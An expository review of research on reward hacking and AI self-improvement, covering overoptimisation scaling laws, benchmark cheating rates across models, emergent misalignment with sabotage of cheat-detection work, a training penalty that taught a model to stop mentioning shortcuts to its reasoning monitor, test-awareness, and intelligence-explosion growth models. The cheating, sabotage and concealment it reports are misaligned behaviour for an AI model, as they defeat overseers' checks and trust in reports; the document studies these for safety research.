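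Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did a similar experiment with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They used its judgements to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

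They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by how far the choice of answers had moved from the original model's, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If d is the square root of that quantity, these curves fit the true quality:

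- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both curves rise and then fall, so a little optimisation helps here too, as it can under Goldilocks' Law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

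Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to better true quality. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised hardly mattered. A 6-billion-parameter model reached its best true quality at almost the same optimisation pressure as a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the gap between proxy score and true score was almost the same for both.

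This seems at odds with the traffic results, which depended heavily on model size. Perhaps the larger traffic networks found a strategy that the smaller ones could not carry out, while both language models could already write answers that exploited the proxy. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Their curves might not hold for a model that could do so.

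*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *HARVE* (2026) complicates the advice to use bigger reward models. It tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the scoring. On average they scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion. The eight models had different makers and training data, both of which Gao and colleagues had held fixed. More computing power makes larger reward models possible, but a larger one from a different maker may be easier to exploit.

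### What a thousandfold faster machine adds

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to convert speed into pressure. Choosing the best of n answers applies ln n − (n − 1)/n units of pressure. Once n is large, multiplying it by a thousand adds about 6.9 units (ln 1,000).

The table shows how this affects true quality if α is 1 and β is 0.2. Both values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, so only the shape of the result matters.

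| Answers to choose from | Pressure | d | True quality, d(1 − 0.2d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1.4 million | 13.2 | 3.63 | 1.00 |

The quality of the chosen answer peaks when it is picked from about 1,400 answers. A machine a thousand times faster could produce 1.4 million in the same time, and the chosen answer would be a fifth worse than at the peak, though still much better than a random one. Losing the whole benefit would take about 200 billion answers. A thousand copies at the old speed would have the same effect as one fast copy, because no answer depends on any other.

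By this measure, speed does little to make a misspecified goal worse. But the figure for 1.4 million answers lies well beyond the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues tested. Their smooth curve also doesn't allow for a rare disaster that only a wider search would find, like the one among the thousand policies described earlier.

Reinforcement learning leaves much less room for overtraining. Gao and colleagues found that its pressure grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. On their reinforcement learning curve, true quality falls back to its starting level when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, whatever α and β are. If the curve holds that far, a developer who trains for about 2.7 times the ideal number of steps loses all the quality that training gained.

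Suppose a model reaches its best quality after a day of training. On a machine a thousand times faster, it would peak after 86 seconds and be back at its starting quality in under four minutes. Developers can avoid this by counting training steps instead of hours and testing the model along the way, but if the tests need human judges, training has to pause until they finish. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the model for moving away from the original did not help, since it had the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

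Fresh feedback should help more. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final quality, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. But people have to judge new answers in every round.

### Cheating by the models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers seldom have a measure of true quality to compare with the proxy when they study today's large commercial models, so they usually set a task with a loophole and count how often the model uses it.

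The research group Palisade asked models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. An older model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Neither model had a realistic chance of winning without cheating, so these rates are weak evidence of how they would behave on work they could finish honestly. How easily a model can see the scoring program may also matter. METR found that o3 hacked 30.4% of runs on a set of research tasks where the program was easier to see, and 0.7% on another set.

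More capable models do not always cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no cheating by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 88.5% of its tasks. The older and weaker GPT-4o completed 79.5% and cheated on 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest cheating rate, at 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares that figure with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the heavy reinforcement learning. One pair of models is limited evidence, but it suggests that the kind of training can matter more than ability.

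Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) provide the longest record across model generations in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They had AI judges check 3,810 passing attempts from five benchmarks for deliberate cheating. Two people also labelled a sample, and the AI judges matched every verdict on which both people agreed. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software. In some of its tasks, the official repair was still in the project's saved history, where an agent could look it up.

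| Model | Tasks passed and examined | Share with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise in cheating fits the idea that stronger models find more loopholes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without cheating, while GPT-5.1 cheated on only one task that GPT-5.6 Sol passed without cheating. The later fall shows that a more capable model does not necessarily use the loopholes it could find. Only a little of the fall came from tasks that the newest models no longer passed, since Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because the tests did not all give the models the same access to the internet and the saved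 history.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested models on hard software repairs in an environment that no longer leaked the answers, and nearly every model still tried to find them. The models searched the project's history, then tried to recover deleted material from its storage, and then searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. The paper attributes this behavior to a habit the models picked up during training, in environments where it used to work. It did not cover OpenAI's GPT models.

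Such persistence can make hardware speed matter, because faster hardware allows more attempts, and more attempts find more loopholes. Luo and colleagues describe a task that had been repaired to block the known route to the answer, but a copy of the answer remained elsewhere on the machine. A model read the copy in one of seven new attempts. If every attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding the copy, ten attempts would have a 79% chance of finding it at least once, and a thousand would be virtually certain to.

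Cheating rates now differ more between companies than between many generations of models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the safety company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios, running each several times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. However, a low rate on one test is little guarantee of a low rate on others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict what it would do in another.

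A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by peralice, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the author calls it tentative. If it holds up, the falling rates of late 2026 partly reflect models' ability to recognise tests.

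### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A model that cheats might have no aim beyond repeating a trick that used to work. Or it might work out what the grader rewards and do that, in which case it would behave well only where the grader rewarded what the developers wanted.

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, and OpenAI designed an experiment to tell these apart. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), reports that they made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the opposite. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although its task required editing that file.

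A version of o3 from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it mostly followed the grader rather than the company's leaders. This looks more like pursuit of a proxy than a leftover habit, because the model had only just learned what the grader rewarded and changed its behaviour to match.

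A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. Bordoloi (2025), in *The Cheating Machine*, describes this as cheating that spirals into sabotage and deceit. When the researchers asked the model to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

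Nobody had rewarded the sabotage, and the researchers think it arose because the model had come to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. This is encouraging because the remedy is only one sentence long. But it also means that a fault in a few programming tests can change a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated situations, where the cause would be hard to trace.

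### Google's accidental penalty

People catch much of this cheating by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, in which they often say openly that they are about to take a shortcut. A developer might be tempted to punish such statements during training. Google did so by mistake in a training run where a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

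Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. As it went on, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, judging by how often terms associated with hacking appeared in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model went on discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

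If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126, so silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming less common.

The accident is itself a small case of reward hacking. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally rewarded it for mentioning them less. This matters more for fast AI because people cannot read as fast as such models write, so overseers have to rely on programs that search the text for warning signs. Those programs miss a shortcut that the model never mentions.

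### Whether longer thinking makes failures more consistent

Arguments about misspecified goals usually assume that a powerful AI will pursue the wrong goal consistently. It might instead fail in a different way each time. Such failures would be dangerous, like industrial accidents, but would not serve a consistent goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which of these happens as models think for longer and grow larger.

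Hägele and colleagues asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error in a model's average behaviour, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the scatter around that average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and the share due to variance is the model's *incoherence*. It ranges from 0, when a model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes are all inconsistent.

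They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every case, the models were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The attempts with longer reasoning were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

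Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about as incoherent or more so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

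Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a rising score does not necessarily mean that the model is becoming more erratic. Suppose a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Its incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though its variance has halved and its total error has fallen by three quarters.

Faster hardware might even make errors more consistent. A developer with more computation can let a model think for longer on each question, which slightly reduced incoherence for most of the models Hägele and colleagues tested. A developer can also run a model many times and average its answers. Averaging 32 answers divides the variance by 32 without changing the bias. In the example just given, this would reduce the larger model's incoherence from 50% to about 3%, and nearly all the remaining error would come from bias.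 Averaging works for questions whose answers can be averaged, but it is much harder for an agent that acts in the world, since it usually cannot undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues say they believe that none of their tasks had a seriously misspecified goal, which is the study's main limitation for the present question. Where the goal is wrong, they expect the consistent error it causes to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. The chess experiment looks like an example, since a model that hacks the game in 88% of its runs is failing very consistently. So the results offer some reassurance about AI that was trained towards a good goal and might drift from it, but very little about AI trained towards a bad one.

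### The missing test of speed

None of these experiments varied only the speed of the hardware. Pan and colleagues changed the precision of an agent's actions, Gao and colleagues the number of answers, and Hägele and colleagues the length of the reasoning. A faster machine can produce more answers and longer reasoning in the same time, but a developer can also get them from a slower machine by waiting.

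Tests of how speed affects the risk should include a supervisor who watches the work at human speed. In most existing tests, nothing else happens while the model thinks, so repeating them on faster chips would teach researchers little. Researchers could run one model at two speeds in a simulated company, with a loophole in its task and a person able to stop it, and count how often it used the loophole to do damage before the person stepped in. Chips that run the same model at very different speeds are already on sale, so the experiment would not be hard to set up.

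The result would depend on how much work it took to cause the damage. Most of the harm in existing tests takes very little work. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Deleting a file takes a single command, so no supervisor would be quick enough to stop it at either speed. A catastrophe would presumably take a great deal of work, but safety tests avoid giving a model the means to cause one.

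Speed would make the most difference in between. Suppose the supervisor needs a minute to notice a problem and react, and the model needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning and commands to do the damage. At 50 tokens a second, the model would take almost seven minutes, and the supervisor could stop it before it had done most of the work. At 750 tokens a second, it would finish in 27 seconds if the other software it used could keep up.

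## Growth models of how quickly AI could improve itself

AI already does part of the work of building its successors. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that this could end in an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. The speed of this process matters because people would have to find and fix a misspecified goal in one generation of AI before the next replaced it.

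Good's argument leaves out how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the problem to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. If the returns on an AI's research are too low, progress fizzles, and a million copies of a genius discover little more than one would. If they are just high enough to sustain growth, it speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. If they are much higher, the AI improves faster than anyone can follow.

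The speed of self-improvement depends on delays as well as returns. In the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 others on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A few of the neutrons came out late, and with the same average but no late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that finds a better algorithm can start using it on the chips it already has, but if it designs a better chip, it has to wait for someone to make it.

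### How long each doubling takes

Yudkowsky left the size of the returns as an open problem. Davidson and Houlden estimate it with a standard economic model of research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought. They consider an AI company where AI does all the research. They use *software* to mean everything that improves AI apart from more computing power. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when some other improvement helps research just as much.

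The most important number in the model is *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of software takes about 1.59 times as much effort as the one before (2^(1/1.5)). But the company now has twice as many AI researchers, so the work takes only 0.79 times as long. If twice as many researchers always did twice as much work, each doubling would take 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

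With r at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, about 4.8 times the length of the first. After that much time the equation gives infinitely good software, so it must stop being accurate before then. With r at 0.7, software still improves without limit, but each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain, if the first doubling takes three months |
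|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 13 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 8 months |

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson used the example of an AI that writes research papers to explain when progress speeds up or slows down. The AI writes three papers in three months, which is enough to double its efficiency, so two copies can run on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. Discoveries can therefore get harder while progress accelerates, as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the last, which is the same condition as r being greater than 1.

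### What faster hardware adds

Doubling the number of researchers seldom doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work and some of it has to happen in order. Suppose the pace of progress grows with the square root of the number of AI copies doing the research, an exponent of 0.5. Ten times as many copies would then make progress about 3.2 times as fast. Running the same number of copies ten times as fast would make progress ten times as fast, if the research requires only thinking, because each copy would do the same work in a tenth of the time without adding duplication.

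The penalty for parallel work also slows a runaway, but it doesn't change whether one happens, which depends only on r. With r at 1.5 and the exponent at 0.5, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, compared with 0.79 without the penalty. Growth then runs away after about 9 times the length of the first doubling, instead of 4.8 times.

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so even very fast researchers may have to wait for results. Davidson and Houlden's median estimates allow for this. By their calculation, running 30 times as many copies of the AI makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while running the same number of copies 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast. The exponents behind these estimates can also be used to estimate roughly the effect of a thousandfold improvement in hardware.

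| What increases a thousandfold | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| Number of AI researchers | 8 times |
| Speed of each AI researcher | 32 times |
| Computing power for experiments | 32 times |
| Number of chips, for both researchers and experiments | 250 times |
| Speed of every chip, for both researchers and experiments | 1,000 times |

The last figure makes sense because a company that did everything on computers would do the same work in a thousandth of the time. The figure of 250 for extra chips may be too high, because Davidson and Houlden's main equation also applies the parallel penalty to experiments, which would lower the figure to about 60. Either way, a thousand times the speed would help considerably more than a thousand times as many chips. The mechanical nanocomputers described earlier are dense but slow, so they would mostly add copies. On these estimates, even a million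 times as many copies would make software progress only 63 times as fast if computing power for experiments did not grow.

Better software may not increase serial speed much either. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, about a millionfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). He thinks it might allow a thousand times as many AI copies, each considerably more capable but thinking only four times as fast. If he is right, very high serial speeds would have to come mainly from hardware.

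### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can speed up its own progress through at least three feedback loops. Better algorithms make AI better at finding new algorithms. Better chips let the same factories produce more computing power, which can run more AI to design chips. AI that can direct robots and run companies could also build more chip factories, whose chips would run still more AI. One cycle of the software loop can take days or weeks, while a new chip design usually takes many months to reach customers and a new factory takes years to build.

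Davidson and Houlden model only the software loop and hold computing power constant. The other loops could matter a great deal when r is below 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling of software takes 2.69 times the effort of the last, so doubling the number of AI researchers is not enough to keep progress from slowing. But if the company's stock of chips also grew by 35% during each doubling, it could run 2.69 times as many researchers, and the pace of progress would hold steady.

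Hardware is now growing about that fast. At the rates from Genewein and colleagues given earlier, spending and cheaper computation together increase computing power by about 39% every three months, and Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled about every three months. If AI researchers then made software double every 11 days, computing power would grow by only about 4% in that time, and progress would slow again. To keep up, chipmakers would have to build factories far faster than they do now.

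Molecular nanotechnology could remove that delay. A factory that copied itself in hours would let the production loop run about as fast as the software loop, and the AI could also get faster chips as well as more of them. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI first improves its software and takes over existing machines, then uses these gains to develop nanotechnology and build much faster processors. The scenario therefore requires the software loop to improve the AI a great deal on ordinary chips before nanotechnology can help.

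### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Houlden start their calculation when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. That speed is plausible because, by the rough measure used earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol running on specialised chips already thinks up to 75 times faster than a person. However, AI cannot yet do all of the research.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much this would speed up software progress at first. Five AI researchers' answers imply a tenfold speed-up, or 28-fold when the researchers added up separate sources of improvement. The economic model gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median, eightfold, with a range from twofold to 32-fold, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easiest discoveries.

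Their estimate of r starts from measurements of image-recognition software by the research group Epoch AI, and then goes through five adjustments.

| What the estimate takes into account | r |
|---|---|
| Measured gains in the efficiency of image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| AI improves after training too, for example through better prompts | 4 |
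| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to try new ideas on | 1.7 |
| Discoveries become harder before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The final figure is only just above 1, and some of the adjustments are little more than informed guesses. A slightly different choice at any step could change the predicted outcome from runaway progress to progress that slows down, which is why Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The two hardware steps reduce the estimate from 4 to 1.7, so much of the doubt about runaway progress comes from the assumption that computing power stays fixed.

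Software improvement also has a limit. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of roughly 10²⁴ operations, while Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times more efficient. They think AI could go well beyond that, for example by learning from better data than people get. They estimate that the total possible improvement is between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit.

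They then draw values at random from all these ranges and run the model many times. The probabilities below are for overall AI progress at recent rates, which Davidson and Houlden assume comes half from software and half from computing power.

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

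The median case produces only a weak explosion. With r starting at 1.2, it falls to 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its limit. With all the median values in the equations, the pace of progress rises by about 15% and then starts to fall, and the first year brings roughly three years' worth of progress. Nearly all of the acceleration comes from the initial jump, when a company suddenly gets a large and fast workforce, rather than from AI repeatedly improving itself. Serial speed is an important part of that jump.

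Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI passes from automating research to superintelligence in about a year. They report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, however, doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than about tenfold. In 2014, Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible, much faster than most of Forethought's results.

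The most recent dispute is about algorithms that help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If many past discoveries were like this, some of the apparent progress in software came from bigger machines and would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for a software explosion but guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms' progress every few months, before the scale of training has changed much. Scale dependence also suggests that a sudden supply of better hardware could make software improve faster, by making previously useless techniques worthwhile.

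### Whether experiments would hold AI back

All of these forecasts depend on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important, and a company gets 900 times as much thinking but no more chips for experiments. Under the kind of equation Davidson and Houlden use, ignoring the penalty for parallel work, progress becomes 30 times as fast. Another common equation treats the two inputs as harder to substitute for each other, so the scarcer one limits progress. With one plausible setting, progress then becomes only nearly twice as fast, and no amount of extra thinking could make it more than twice as fast.

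Economists call the number that distinguishes these cases the *elasticity of substitution*. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1 and say this is an important assumption. They report interviews for *AI 2027* in which AI researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly if they had a tenth of the computing power. The first equation predicts a 68% slowdown and the second predicts 82%. The interviews suggest that experiments are less of a bottleneck than either equation implies. However, the researchers were guessing, and a company with 900 times as much thinking would have far less than a tenth of the usual computing power for each idea.

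In the 2023 talk, Davidson called the need for experiments the strongest objection to a rapid takeoff but doubted it was decisive. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and learn more from the results. They could also work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

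Training a new model from scratch takes months, which could also slow AI self-improvement. Davidson argues that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If better algorithms had made training 10,000 times more efficient, the company could train for one month instead of three and still do the equivalent of more than 3,000 times as much training as before. This works only when algorithms are already improving very quickly, so it helps to sustain an intelligence explosion more than to start one.

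### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such rapid growth is very unlikely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants that AI might reach human-level intelligence, but disputes the claim that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that a claim this extraordinary needs many excellent reasons in its favour, and that showing it is possible is not enough.

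Rapid growth often flattens out. In 1960 researchers fitted a curve to the world's accelerating population growth and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion. Thorstad notes that one of Bostrom's models has the same shape. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

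Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so the industry had to greatly increase its research effort to maintain that rate.

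The growth models already account for ideas getting harder to find, since r is lower when this happens faster. In these terms, Thorstad's example of chips supports a runaway. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about 4 doublings. That gives an r of about 5. If the researchers had been programs that doubled in number whenever the transistor count did, chip design would have accelerated.

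However, the models measure efficiency, and predicting intelligence from efficiency takes a further assumption. Twice as many transistors do not make a computer twice as intelligent, nor do twice as many AI researchers make AI twice as intelligent. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI's abilities about as much as it has recently. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown this to hold over many orders of magnitude.

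Thorstad also cites bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, if AI cannot speed up a tenth of an algorithm, the whole can become at most ten times faster. That is a sound argument against infinite growth, but Davidson described a tenfold acceleration as very scary in a 2023 talk. It would be like going from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4 in one year, but starting from AI that could already do the work of the best researchers.

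Thorstad's case is therefore much stronger against an explosion that leaves people as far behind AI as mice are behind people than against a speedup that fits three years of progress into one. Even that smaller speedup could make a misspecified goal dangerous if AI improved faster than people could check it.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

Researchers can now compare these growth models with what happens inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly. But people still set the priorities and judged the results, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Planning made up a very small part of what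 the agents wrote.

OpenAI published its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

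These figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than they might suggest. Forethought's exponents also imply a smaller speedup. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, adding 3.1 agent workdays to each human one would raise total labour to 4.1 times its old level. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 for extra copies, software progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast.

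METR, an outside group, has tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. AP (2026) reported from METR's findings that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

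AI agents may not have caused the faster pace. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much. That change came when OpenAI started training models to reason at length. Anthropic's speed-up came about a year later and looks much the same, so Anthropic might simply have adopted the same technique later. If so, the doubling was a single step, not the start of a feedback loop. A further speed-up without any such new technique would be better evidence for a loop, but it may be hard to detect because the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

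The balance between software and hardware may also differ from what Forethought assumed. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) says that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes a large part of the recent gains in AI's abilities to better algorithms, not just more computing power. McCandlish thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier of AI's abilities, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

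AI could improve itself faster if software drives more of its progress. If software supplies three-quarters of progress instead of half, making software improve eight times as fast makes overall progress six times as fast instead of four, even with no new chips. But AI may have less room to improve if it can automate research after only 10²⁶ operations of training, because it would then start only 100 times less efficient than human learning instead of 10,000 times.

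McCandlish's figures make an intelligence explosion on existing hardware more plausible, and in that sense make nanocomputers less important. Hardware still matters because researchers discover algorithms by running experiments, which require computing power. McCandlish also calls computing power an important foundation of AI research.

### Whether safety research would speed up as well

A fast AI could also work on finding and correcting misspecified goals. OpenAI hopes an automated AI researcher will also do safety research, but says it cannot assume safety will keep pace. If capability and safety research both became eight times faster, there would be as much safety research for each step in capability as there is now, but people would have less calendar time to act on it.

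The two might not speed up equally. OpenAI's agents are already far better at some kinds of research than others, and an AI with a wrong goal might do worse at safety work in particular. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, a model that had learned to cheat tried to sabotage work on detecting such cheating 12% of the time.

Suppose that AIs doing research were half as productive at safety research as at capability research. A company that used them to do eight years' worth of capability research in a year would do only four years' worth of safety research. If the AIs hid the difference, the company might not notice that safety research was falling behind.

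Safety research would be harder to automate than capabilities research, even with a willing AI. A company can tell whether a new algorithm trains a better model by measuring the model's performance, but it has no equally good test of whether a model's goals are right. If it rewards AIs for safety research that looks convincing, it is using another proxy for what it wants. People would have to check much of the work themselves. If a quarter of safety research had to happen at human speed, AI could make the whole at most four times faster.

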